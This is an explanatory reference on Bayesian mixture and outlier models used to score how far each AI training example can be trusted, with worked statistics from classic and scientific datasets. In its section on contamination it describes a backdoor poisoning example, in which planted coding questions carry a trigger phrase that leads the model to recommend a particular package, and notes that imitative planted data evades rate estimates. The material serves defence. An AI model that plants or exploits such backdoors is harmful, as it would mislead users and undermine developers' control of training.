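# Probabilistic trust scores for AI training data: Bayesian outlier and mixture models

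## Why some training examples cannot be trusted

A Bayesian outlier model assumes that each observation in a dataset came from either the good distribution, which is the process an analyst wants to learn about, or the contaminating distribution, which is the process that produced errors and data that don't belong. The model then computes the probability that each observation came from the contaminating distribution. Statisticians worked with models of this kind in the 1960s. In 2025 and 2026, machine learning researchers applied the same reasoning to the examples that train language models, hoping to preserve a model's safe behaviour while it learns something new.

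### How an aligned model learns from further data

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Developers then align it, which *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes as shaping its behaviour to match stated human goals and constraints. This extra training uses far less computation. For OpenAI's early assistant InstructGPT, training on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (Türkoğlu, 2026).

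A demonstration is a prompt and an answer for the model to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer adjusts the model to make each token of the answer more probable given the prompt. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the prompt does not count towards the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The procedure does not distinguish good answers from bad ones, so the model learns to produce both.

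A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label that names the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score $s$. The usual assumption is that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded label. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the reward model and applies a loss of the same form to the language model itself, with a fixed reference copy as the baseline.

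A wrong label can affect a reward model much more than a correct one. Suppose the model already scores the better answer two points above the worse one, which gives the better answer an 88% chance of winning. A correct label then widens the score gap by an amount proportional to 0.12, because the model has little left to learn from it. A flipped label, which names the worse answer as the better, narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.88, more than seven times as much.

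Training usually continues after a model's release, as organisations adapt aligned models to new domains and tasks. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes each such step as a risk to the behaviour that made the model safe to deploy, and *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that even harmless data can damage that behaviour. Alignment-preserving training is further training that aims to keep the safe behaviour intact. *GR-SAP* (2026) names two common strategies: limit how far the tuned model may drift from the original, or mix alignment data into the new material. The mixing strategy needs an alignment dataset, a trusted set of examples of safe behaviour, typically harmful requests paired with safe answers. Trust scores offer another approach, which is to change how much each new example counts.

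### Where the data comes from

The problem is plainest when a provider fine-tunes models for customers, because it trains on files that they upload and that it had no part in writing. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for this situation and cites OpenAI's service as an example. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Google Cloud still lets customers tune Google's models on their own datasets, as described in *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

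Developers who assemble their own data know more about it, though often less than one might expect. Lambert describes how a developer buying human preference data signs a contract with a vendor, agrees on detailed instructions, and receives weekly batches of labels from a workforce that the vendor manages. The developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of their quality. Other labels come from users of a chat product who pick one of two answers, or from another AI model acting as judge. Lambert considers this collection work one of the most opaque parts of the whole process, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

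Public datasets can also be hard to judge example by example. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) examined five open preference datasets and found that some contain only a chosen and a rejected answer, with no indication of how much better the chosen one is, and that the chosen answer is not always better. Demonstrations have a somewhat clearer history because, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a single organisation usually compiles the set. But organisations increasingly use one model to write training data for another. The instructions used to train Stanford's Alpaca model, for instance, came from GPT-3.5. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) reports the same growth in synthetic data, along with public datasets that specify no licence. A trainer may therefore know who published a dataset but not which person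 or model wrote a given example.

### Three kinds of contamination

The most common problem is a wrong label. For example, an annotator comparing two answers about why water boils sooner on a mountain may prefer the correct one but click on the other. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, list inattention, misunderstanding and systematic bias among the causes. A label can be correct even when both answers are false because, as Lambert stresses, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other.

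A training example can be harmful even if nobody made a mistake. For example, a firm might upload two thousand chat logs from its support desk, including a few in which a caller asks how to get into a former partner's email account and the agent explains. The logs are accurate and the answers fit the questions, but a model that imitates them learns to help with such requests. Training on data that weakens safe behaviour in this way is called harmful fine-tuning, whether or not the person who supplied the data meant harm.

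Data planted by an attacker may contain no mistakes and nothing offensive. For example, an attacker might add a few hundred coding questions to a public dataset, each containing the same odd phrase and paired with working code that loads the same obscure software package. A model trained on this data may then recommend that package whenever the phrase appears. Security researchers call the phrase a trigger and the hidden behavior a backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "clean label" for attacks whose examples must pass a human check that the label is correct. Planted data can be a threat even when it makes up a small share of the dataset, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of planted examples.

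These categories overlap, because an attacker can also flip labels or upload openly harmful answers. They differ, for a detector, in what the bad example conflicts with. A flipped label conflicts with the other labels on similar pairs, and a harmful answer conflicts with the alignment dataset. A carefully planted example may conflict with nothing the trainer has. A score built to detect one kind may therefore miss another. A safety filter will pass a flipped label on two polite answers about roses, and a method that looks for flipped labels cannot be used on a demonstration, which has no preference label. Even within preference data, Djuhera and colleagues found that neither filtering on prompt quality nor filtering on a reward model's score was sufficient alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, add that the same examples can have little effect in one training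 set and create a backdoor in another, which checking each example in isolation can miss.

### Deleting, keeping and weighting

Most ways of handling suspect data fit one formula. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss of example $i$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $w_i$ be its data weight, the number that multiplies this loss. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

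A trainer who deletes examples by rule gives those examples a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 1, while one who uses all the data gives every example a weight of 1.

Deletion is easy to explain, and it works when the rule is good. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model suppressed unwanted capabilities, and that the suppression held up in tests with up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Djuhera and colleagues drew selectively on their five preference datasets and removed noisy and redundant pairs. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and produced better models. But a fixed rule applies the same standard whatever the model is for. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud service describes a check that fails a training job when harmful content exceeds a set severity level. A customer,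 Ayala (2025), complained in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that the check had rejected violent examples essential to the classifier the customer was building. Violent text contaminates the training data of a chatbot, which will imitate it, but a classifier needs such text to learn to recognise violence.

Training on everything avoids that loss and is a reasonable default. Lambert observes that a model can recover from some noise in its demonstrations if other training stages follow. But this approach weights every example equally, and Cao and colleagues object that an accidental click then counts as much as a careful judgement. The arithmetic above shows that the click can have an even larger effect.

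Bayesian methods infer how far to trust each example, so an example can be given partial weight instead of being either kept in full or deleted. The weights come from the data, not from a threshold fixed in advance. One objection is that small weights add up. A thousand harmful examples at a weight of 0.02 have the same total weight as twenty at full strength. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) raises this concern about severely harmful examples. Its method therefore discards all but a fixed number of the highest-weighted examples, then trains on those it keeps with unequal weights.

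A trust score is any number that expresses how much a trainer should trust an example. Cao and colleagues compute one kind, the probability that a label is correct. Hu and colleagues infer another, a data weight that need not be a probability.

### Bayes' rule with one small example

Suppose a trainer believes that one preference label in ten is flipped. The contamination rate $\pi$ is then 0.1, and this is the prior, the probability assumed before looking at a particular label. For one odd-looking label, the model gives an 80% probability that the rejected answer is the better one. If that figure is right, the probability of getting the recorded label is 0.2 if the label is good and 0.8 if it is flipped. These two numbers are likelihoods, the probabilities of the observation under each explanation. The posterior is the probability of an explanation given the observation. Here it is the contamination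 probability $r$, the probability that this label is flipped.

Bayes' rule connects the three. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

$$\frac{r}{1-r} \;=\; \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{contaminating})}{p(x \mid \text{good})}.$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 9 and $r$ is 4/13, or about 0.31. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such pairs, 900 have good labels and 100 have flipped labels. The label names the answer that the model disfavours in 180 of the 900 and 80 of the 100, so 80 of these 260 labels are flipped, or about 0.31. The label is suspicious but still more likely to be right than wrong.

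The example treated the 10% and the 80% as known. In practice, a trainer has to estimate both from the same possibly contaminated data. Identifying the flipped labels requires a good model, but training one requires knowing which labels are flipped. Two families of methods address this circular problem.

- Expectation-maximisation starts from a guess, computes each example's posterior probability under that guess, re-estimates the model and the rates with those probabilities as weights, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle.
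- Monte Carlo sampling draws many random values from the posterior and works with the draws where no exact formula is available; Langevin sampling, one form of it, produces the draws by taking gradient steps towards more probable values and adding random noise to each step.

Cao and colleagues use expectation-maximisation for preference labels, and Hu and colleagues use Langevin sampling to infer data weights and model parameters together.

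Either method will give every example in the file a number that looks precise. The first question for the rest of this reference is whether that precision is justified. A contamination probability is calibrated if, of all the examples that receive the value 0.31, about 31% really are contaminated. A data weight of 0.31 does not imply any such frequency, and its meaning is not obvious. The second question is how much of the score comes from the prior. The odd label in the example would have had a contamination probability of 0.04 if the trainer had assumed that 1% of labels are flipped, and 0.73 if the trainer had assumed 40%.

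## The probability that an observation is contaminated

A Bayesian outlier model applies the rule from the flipped-label example to every observation in a dataset. Its standard form is a two-component mixture.

### From a hidden indicator to a mixture

A dataset contains $n$ observations, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Each has a hidden indicator $z_i$, which equals 1 if the observation came from the contaminating distribution and 0 if it came from the good one. The analyst never sees the indicators, and assumes in advance only that each equals 1 with probability $\pi$, the contamination rate. Let $g(x \mid \theta)$ be the density of the good distribution at $x$ and $c(x \mid \theta)$ the density of the contaminating distribution, where $\theta$ is the unknown parameters of both. Densities are used for continuous measurements where probabilities would be used for labels. A distribution's density at $x$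 is higher when the distribution is more likely to produce values close to $x$.

The joint probability of an observation and its indicator is then

$$p(x_i, z_i \mid \theta, \pi) = \big[(1-\pi)\,g(x_i \mid \theta)\big]^{1-z_i}\,\big[\pi\,c(x_i \mid \theta)\big]^{z_i}.$$

The exponents act as a switch. When $z_i = 0$, the second bracket becomes 1 and drops out, and when $z_i = 1$ the first one does. Since nobody knows which case holds, the analyst adds the two together. The result is the mixture likelihood:

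$$p(x_i \mid \theta, \pi) = (1-\pi)\,g(x_i \mid \theta) + \pi\,c(x_i \mid \theta).$$

If the observations are independent given the parameters, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of $n$ such sums. Twenty observations can be divided into good and contaminated in $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways. Multiplying twenty two-term sums gives the same number as adding up the probabilities of all these divisions, with much less computation.

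The contamination probability is the contaminating term's share of the total:

$$r_i(\theta, \pi) = \frac{\pi\,c(x_i \mid \theta)}{(1-\pi)\,g(x_i \mid \theta) + \pi\,c(x_i \mid \theta)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule again, written with probabilities instead of odds. An observation that the good distribution rarely produces gets a high $r$ only if the contaminating distribution explains it better. Hogg, Bovy and Lang (2010), in *Data analysis recipes*, therefore stress that a model of the data has to generate the bad points as well as the good ones. They use a normal distribution for the bad points and concede that it must be wrong in detail, but they think the method gets its power from modelling those points at all.

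### A worked example

Let the good distribution be $N(0, 1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the contaminating distribution be $N(0, 10^2)$, which has the same centre and ten times the spread, and let the contamination rate be 5%. For an observation at 3, the good density is $0.3989\,e^{-4.5} \approx 0.00443$ and the contaminating density is $0.03989\,e^{-0.045} \approx 0.0381$. Then

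$$r = \frac{0.05 \times 0.0381}{0.95 \times 0.00443 + 0.05 \times 0.0381} \approx 0.31.$$

The same calculation at other values gives:

| Observation | Good density | Contaminating density | Likelihood ratio | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.0399 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0540 | 0.0391 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.00443 | 0.0381 | 8.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.000134 | 0.0368 | 275 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | 0.0352 | 23,700 | 0.999 |

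The good distribution produces values as far out as 3 only about once in 370 draws. An observation at 3 is still more likely to be good than contaminated, because good observations outnumber contaminated ones by 19 to 1.

Most of the change in $r$ happens over a short range of distances from the centre, and $r$ passes 0.5 at a distance of 3.26. It never falls to zero, because the contaminating distribution also produces values near the centre. About a quarter of contaminated observations land within 3.26 of the centre, so the model gives each of them a probability of contamination below 0.5, even though all its assumptions are correct.

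### Why the score is an average

The formula for $r_i(\theta, \pi)$ needs values for the parameters, and in practice the analyst has only estimates. Plugging in the best estimate treats it as certain. The correct contamination probability averages over all the possible values, in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$r_i = \int r_i(\theta, \pi)\; p(\theta, \pi \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)\; d\theta\, d\pi \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} r_i\big(\theta^{(s)}, \pi^{(s)}\big).$$

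The sum on the right uses $S$ draws from the posterior, which a Monte Carlo sampler can produce. The analyst computes the score for each draw and takes the mean.

The difference can be large. Suppose that, given the data, the common centre of the two distributions is equally likely to be $-1$ or $+1$. The best single estimate is 0, which gives the observation at 3 a score of 0.31, as before. But this observation is either 4 or 2 from the centre, where the scores are 0.94 and 0.04, and their average is 0.49. For the observation at 5, the average is 0.97, compared with 0.999 from the single estimate. The probability that this observation is good is therefore about 3%, about forty times the probability from the single estimate.

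### How the model became practical

Box and Tiao published the model in 1968, in *A Bayesian approach to some outlier problems*. Their good and contaminating distributions have the same centre but different widths, as in the example above. Sivia later noted in *Dealing with Duff Data* that Box and Tiao averaged over the unknown measurement error but not over the contamination rate or the extra width. They preferred to check how much the results changed with the assumed values of those two parameters, which Sivia found a little odd.

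A decade later, Box (1979) defended the general approach in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*. Statisticians were then making estimators resistant to outliers, mostly through ad hoc changes to standard methods. Box argued that they should change the model instead and keep the standard estimation methods. He wrote that an empirical procedure implies some unstated model anyway, and that there is often great virtue in making its assumptions explicit.

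Computation held the approach back. The product of mixtures is easy to evaluate for one setting of the parameters, but integrating it exactly over all settings means multiplying it out into $2^n$ terms. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991), in *Bayesian analysis of outlier problems using the Gibbs sampler*, cite a 1980 assessment that three such models, including Box and Tiao's, worked only for small samples unless the analyst considered at most two outliers. With 15 observations, that restriction cuts the number of terms from 32,768 to 121.

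Verdinelli and Wasserman avoided the expansion with Gibbs sampling, a Monte Carlo method that draws one group of unknowns at a time while holding the rest fixed. In their version of the model, a contaminated observation comes from a normal distribution whose centre has shifted by an unknown amount. The sampler repeats these steps:

1. Treat the indicators and shifts as known. Subtract the shift from each contaminated observation, then draw a new mean and variance for the good distribution from the corrected data.
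2. Treat the mean and variance as known. Compute each observation's contamination probability and set its indicator to 1 with that probability.
3. Draw a new shift for each observation.
4. If the contamination rate is unknown, count how many indicators equal 1 and draw a new rate given that count.

Each step is a standard calculation, and the contamination probability is the average of the values from step 2 over many runs. Extending the code from a known rate to an unknown one took one extra four-line function.

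Verdinelli and Wasserman tried the method on Darwin's data, 15 differences in height between cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants. Two of the differences, $-67$ and $-48$, are well below the others. At a contamination rate of 5%, these two had contamination probabilities of almost 0.40 and slightly over 0.20, and the next highest was 0.075. Analysts usually regard both differences as possible outliers, yet neither probability reached 0.5. The sampler also gave a probability of 0.435 that the dataset contained no contaminated observations. When Verdinelli and Wasserman treated the rate as unknown, that figure rose to 0.670 and the highest contamination probability fell, while the estimate of the average difference hardly changed. The estimate of the average was therefore more stable than the contamination probabilities of individual observations.

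The paper also covers yes-or-no data, where contamination means a switched answer, the same problem as a flipped preference label. In one survey, 21 of 104 college students said they had beaten someone up. With a prior centred on 10% of answers being switched, a "yes" had a 0.35 probability of having been switched and a "no" had a 0.01 probability. "Yes" answers are rare, so even a few switched "no" answers make up a large share of the "yes" answers.

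Scores vary more when a model predicts each answer separately. Verdinelli and Wasserman fitted such a model to 23 space shuttle launches, predicting damage to the rubber O-rings from the temperature of the joint. Damage was more likely in the cold, so damage on a warm day looked suspicious. The score was 0.22 for a case at 75°F, 0.14 for each case at 70°F, and 0.05 for one at 63°F. An earlier analysis had not flagged the 63°F launch. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest that the cause may have been masking, in which several outliers together distort a fit so that none of them stands out. Averaging over the indicators reduces the problem, because in some draws the sampler treats the other outliers as contaminated and fits the model without their influence.

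### Two ways to distrust an error bar

Sivia returned to the model almost thirty years after Box and Tiao and compared it with an alternative. Both models assume that the true standard deviation $\sigma$ of a measurement may be larger than $\sigma_0$, the standard deviation that the experimenter quotes as its error bar.

The "good-and-bad data" formulation is Box and Tiao's mixture. With probability $1 - \pi$ the quoted error bar is correct, and with probability $\pi$ it should be larger by some factor. Sivia's conservative formulation treats the quoted error bar as a lower limit. The true value can then be anything from $\sigma_0$ upwards, with a prior density proportional to $1/\sigma$. Averaging over $\sigma$, with no upper limit, gives a likelihood proportional to

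$$\frac{1}{|x-\mu|}\;\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{|x-\mu|}{\sigma_0\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the value that the model predicts and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. For a large discrepancy the likelihood falls only as fast as $1/|x-\mu|$, so a single wild point has little power to drag the fit towards it.

Sivia compared the conservative formulation and the mixture model on simulated points along a line of slope 10, with outliers among them. Ordinary least squares, which assumes every error bar is correct, gave a slope of $-1.5 \pm 0.8$. The conservative formulation gave $10.0 \pm 1.7$ and the mixture model gave $9.7 \pm 0.9$. Even in a test with no outliers, the conservative formulation gave an error bar about twice as large as least squares did.

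Sivia's optimisation routine, starting from the least-squares answer, worked well for the conservative formulation but much less well for the mixture. A mixture likelihood can have several peaks, each corresponding to a different choice of which points are bad. In the simplest case, two measurements disagree strongly and one of them is probably wrong, but it is impossible to tell which without a third measurement.

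### Twenty points and a line

Hogg and colleagues turned the mixture into a widely copied procedure. Their example has 20 points, each with its own error bar. Least squares on points 5 to 20 gives a slope of $2.24 \pm 0.11$. Adding the first four points changes the slope by many times its stated uncertainty, to $1.08 \pm 0.08$, and shrinks that uncertainty.

The mixture model used by Hogg and colleagues gives each point an indicator of whether it is bad, and adds three unknowns: the contamination rate, and the mean and variance of the bad points. That makes 23 unknowns besides the slope and intercept, more than there are data points. Summing out the indicators leaves five unknowns in total, which a simple sampler can handle. Every point has the same prior probability of being bad, but the posterior probabilities can differ widely, and Hogg and colleagues note that they provide an objective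 ranking of the points.

Others have since rerun the example and examined that ranking. PyMC3's *GLM*, a worked example in the documentation of a Python library for Bayesian modelling, flagged points 2, 3 and 4 in at least 95% of its draws. The order of the remaining points varied slightly between runs, apparently because a few different solutions had almost the same probability. In a later version, also called *GLM*, Sedar, Wiecki and colleagues (2021) flagged the same three points and suggested investigating points 1, 12 and 16. The average contamination rate was about 0.35 (seven points) in the earlier version and 0.27 (five or six points) in the later one.

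The data table explains this pattern. Points 2, 3 and 4 are about 7, 12 and 18 error bars from the line through points 5 to 20. Point 1 misses the line by more than 100 units, but it has the largest error bar, so it is only 1.8 error bars away. Points 12 and 16 are about as many error bars away as point 1. Any model of this kind will flag points 2, 3 and 4, but small changes in the fitted line or the inferred rate can reorder points 1, 12 and 16. A trainer who discards the top few examples on such a list can expect the same result from another run, but a cut through the middle of the list may remove different examples each time. Both versions of the exercise call their 95% cutoff subjective.

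The scores also depend on accurate error bars. When Hogg and colleagues halved them, the inferred distribution of the contamination rate became much worse, and a fit to the 16 points near the line had more than one plausible answer. In the worked example, if the analyst wrongly takes the good distribution to have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the contamination probability of an unremarkable observation at 2 rises from 0.04 to 0.88.

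### Heavy tails without an indicator

An analyst who only wants a good estimate of the line can leave out the indicator and use a single distribution with heavier tails, meaning one that produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. The usual choice is Student's $t$. With centre $\mu$, scale $\sigma$ and residual $u = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, its density is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1 + \frac{u^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

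The parameter $\nu$ controls how heavy the tails are. About 20% of observations fall more than three scale units from the centre at $\nu = 1$, and about 6% do at $\nu = 3$. As $\nu$ grows, the distribution approaches the normal.

This model also has a hidden variable for each observation. Verdinelli and Wasserman write the $t$ distribution as a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2/w_i$, where $w_i$ follows a gamma distribution (a standard distribution for positive numbers) with mean 1. A small $w_i$ means that the observation is unreliable. Given the residual, $w_i$ follows another gamma distribution, whose mean is

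$$\mathbb{E}[w_i \mid u_i] = \frac{\nu + 1}{\nu + u_i^2}.$$

This is the weight that the model implicitly gives to the observation. An observation pulls the estimated centre towards itself in proportion to its weight times its residual. The mixture in the worked example also implies a weight, $1 - r + r/100$, in which the last term appears because even the contaminating distribution, with 100 times the variance, pulls slightly towards the data. The two schemes compare as follows:

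| Distance from centre | Weight under the mixture | Weight under Student's $t$, $\nu = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The mixture barely reduces the weight of ordinary observations but drops extreme ones abruptly, while the $t$ distribution starts reducing weights at smaller deviations and gives even extreme observations some weight. The $t$ weights exceed 1 near the centre, so they are not probabilities.

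The $t$ model suits an analyst who needs the fit but not a list of suspect observations. Sedar and colleagues found that it gave a very similar line to the mixture model and ran faster, while their mixture sampler produced many divergences, a warning that it was not exploring the posterior reliably. The mixture is better when someone will act on individual scores or knows something about the bad data, or when contamination is rare and well separated from the rest of the data. A $t$ distribution is symmetric with a single peak, so it cannot represent a separate cluster of bad observations, such as many near-identical examples from one attacker.

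### Current use in astronomy and fusion research

Martin and Mortlock (2025) chose the $t$ distribution for t-cup, a general line-fitting tool they describe in *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy*. They worried less about a few extreme outliers than about many moderate ones, which are hard to spot but still affect the result. Their model infers $\nu$ along with the other parameters, so it can approach a normal distribution when the data are clean, which limits the precision lost by allowing for outliers. In their tests on 100 normally distributed points, a $t$ model with $\nu$ fixed near 1 gave an uncertainty up to about 20% larger than a normal model did.

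One of the simulations used to test t-cup closely resembles the worked example, with 90% of points scattered around the true relationship with one standard deviation and 10% with a standard deviation ten times larger. The normal model's estimates were significantly biased, while t-cup recovered the correct values. This is useful evidence because the data came from a mixture, not a $t$ distribution. Real measurements of 39 quasars were used to estimate the slope between brightness relative to a theoretical limit and the shape of the X-ray spectrum. An established method that assumes normal distributions gave $1.40 \pm 0.60$, and t-cup gave $2.00 \pm 0.33$. The true slope is unknown, so this comparison shows only that the assumption affects the answer. On 31 active galaxies, t-cup agreed with an earlier analysis that also used $t$ distributions.

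Astronomers have combined the two approaches to identify contaminated points. Wang and Taylor (2021), in *Controlling Outlier Contamination In Multimessenger Time-domain Searches For Supermassive Binary Black Holes*, note that searches for pairs of black holes usually delete points beyond a set distance from a fitted curve, with a threshold that differs from survey to survey. Their model keeps an indicator for each point but gives every contaminated point its own unknown variance. The good points then follow a normal distribution and the contaminated ones a $t$ distribution. The analyst gets a contamination probability for each point without having to fix one variance for all the contaminated points.

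Fusion researchers have put Box and Tiao's original form into routine use. In *Automated Outlier-Robust Bayesian Profile Fitting for Magnetically Confined Plasmas*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) fit curves of temperature, density and rotation inside KSTAR, a Korean reactor that confines hot plasma with magnets. Each instrument has many channels, and any of them can fail in ways its error bar does not reflect. By default, they set the contamination rate to 0.003 and make the contaminating distribution 20 times as wide as the error bar. With these values, the contamination probability passes 0.5 when a measurement is about 4.2 error bars from the fitted curve, so ordinary scatter has almost no effect on the scores. They average each channel's score over the draws from the sampler, as described above.

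In one temperature measurement, the mixture model flagged three of 27 channels. It estimated the width of the steep region at the plasma's edge as 0.121 in normalised units, compared with 0.283 for a fit that assumed every error bar was correct. Kim and colleagues consider the narrower edge more plausible and report that it matches the unflagged channels. Some of that agreement is automatic because the model gives little weight to any channel that doesn't fit its curve. The researchers leave checks against independent instruments for future work.

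Kim and colleagues also ran the method on 248 moments from the same experiment. One channel near the core kept a high score for much of the time, which is a better reason to inspect an instrument than a single high value. They warn against reading the scores as a record of faults, because the plasma can have a shape that their curve cannot represent, and the model will then flag accurate measurements. They describe the rate of 0.003 as an operational setting, not an estimate of how often channels fail. A score of 0.5 therefore means that a reading is 4.2 error bars from the curve, not that half of such readings are faulty. They propose using the scores as provisional labels to train automatic fault detectors, if instrument experts review them first.

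## Estimating how much of a dataset is contaminated

Kim and colleagues set the contamination rate by hand, while Hogg and colleagues inferred it from the data. Trainers rarely know how many bad examples a file contains, which is a reason to infer the rate. Doing so requires an assumption about the contaminating distribution, because even unlimited data and a perfect description of the good distribution are not enough to determine the rate.

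### A minimum but no maximum

A trainer sorts training examples into three categories, A, B and C. Good examples fall into them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The shares in a new file are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it has fewer A examples and more C examples than expected from a clean file.

The good part of the file contributes $(1-\pi) \times 0.6$ to category A. This cannot exceed the 0.5 that the trainer observed, so $1-\pi$ is at most 5/6 and the contamination rate is at least 1/6. Categories B and C give weaker limits. In general, if $f(x)$ is the density of the observed data and $g(x)$ the density of the good distribution, then

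$$1-\pi \;\le\; \min_x \frac{f(x)}{g(x)}.$$

Once the trainer picks a rate, the contaminating distribution is whatever remains after subtracting the good part. The contamination probability follows from the same subtraction:

$$r(x) = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}.$$

At the minimum rate, an example in category C has a contamination probability of $1 - \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{0.1}{0.2}$, or about 0.58. Higher rates are also possible:

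| Contamination rate | Contaminating distribution | $r$ in A | $r$ in B | $r$ in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row reproduces the observed shares exactly, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. A higher contamination rate can always fit the same shares if the contaminating distribution is more like the good one. At a rate of 1, the whole file comes from a contaminating process whose output resembles good data fairly well.

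The order of the categories is the same at every rate below 1, with C the most suspicious and A the least. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) show in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that, for every contamination rate above zero, ranking observations by $f/g$ gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio of the contaminating density to the good one. A trainer therefore doesn't need the rate to read the most suspicious examples first, but does need it to multiply each example's loss by $1-r$.

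### The assumption that fixes the rate

Blanchard, Lee and Scott made the rate identifiable by requiring that the contaminating distribution contain no share of the good one. Later papers call this condition irreducibility. To state it precisely, let $c(x)$ be the contaminating density and let

$$\gamma = \min_x \frac{c(x)}{g(x)}$$

be the largest share of the good distribution that one could extract from the contaminating distribution. Irreducibility means that $\gamma = 0$. Exactly one way of splitting the data satisfies it, and that split has the lowest possible rate. In the example this is the rate of 1/6, where the contaminating distribution never produces an A.

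If irreducibility fails, a method that relies on it converges to $\pi(1-\gamma)$ instead of $\pi$, so it always underestimates the contamination. For example, if half the file came from the distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), then $\gamma$ would be 2/3 and the estimate would approach 1/6 instead of 1/2. According to *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023), almost all earlier methods for estimating the share of a known distribution in a mixture assumed irreducibility or something stricter.

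For training data, the assumption is that the good process produces some kind of example that the contaminating process practically never does. This is plausible when the contamination is a batch of answers to dangerous requests and the good data include algebra exercises. It is much less plausible when an attacker imitates the good data. If 100 of 1,000 examples are planted, and 80 of those match ordinary examples on every feature the trainer measures, the estimated rate will be 2% instead of 10%. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out more generally that, with discrete data, the assumption fails whenever every example could have come from either process. Preference labels come close to this if the two answers in every pair are about equally good, since a careful annotator and a careless one could both have chosen either answer.

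The standard outlier model also violates irreducibility, though only slightly. In the earlier worked example, 5% of observations came from a normal distribution ten times as wide as the good one. The ratio of the contaminating density to the good density is lowest at the centre, where it is 0.1, so the data alone show only that the contamination rate is at least 4.5%. For two normal distributions with different means, *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) notes that irreducibility holds if the good one is at least as wide as the contaminating one. Outlier models usually assume that the contaminating distribution is wider.

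### Two other ways to fix the rate

An analyst can instead restrict the shape of the contaminating distribution. *Parsimonious mixtures of multivariate contaminated normal distributions* (Punzo and McNicholas, 2013) models each cluster with two normal distributions that share a centre, one for good data and one with a larger spread for contamination. It proves that, under mild conditions on the clusters, the data determine every parameter, including the contamination rate. Recent models still build on this result, including the one in *Nonparametric contaminated Gaussian mixture of regressions* (Skhosana and Yao, 2026).

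In the worked example, assuming normal distributions recovers the full 5%. The extra half a percentage point consists of contaminated observations near the centre, where good observations greatly outnumber them. The model estimates their number by extending the normal curve inwards from the tails, so this part of the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape. Punzo and McNicholas acknowledge that their model cannot represent lopsided contamination or a tight group of outliers.

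The other option is to check some examples by hand. Zhu and colleagues prove that the rate becomes identifiable if the analyst knows how likely the most trustworthy examples in some region are to be good. In the three-category file, a trainer might have an expert read a large sample of the A examples. If 80% are good, then $(1-\pi) \times 0.6/0.5 = 0.8$, which gives a rate of 1/3 and also determines the scores in B and C. If the expert will say only that at most 90% of the A examples are good, the minimum rate still rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

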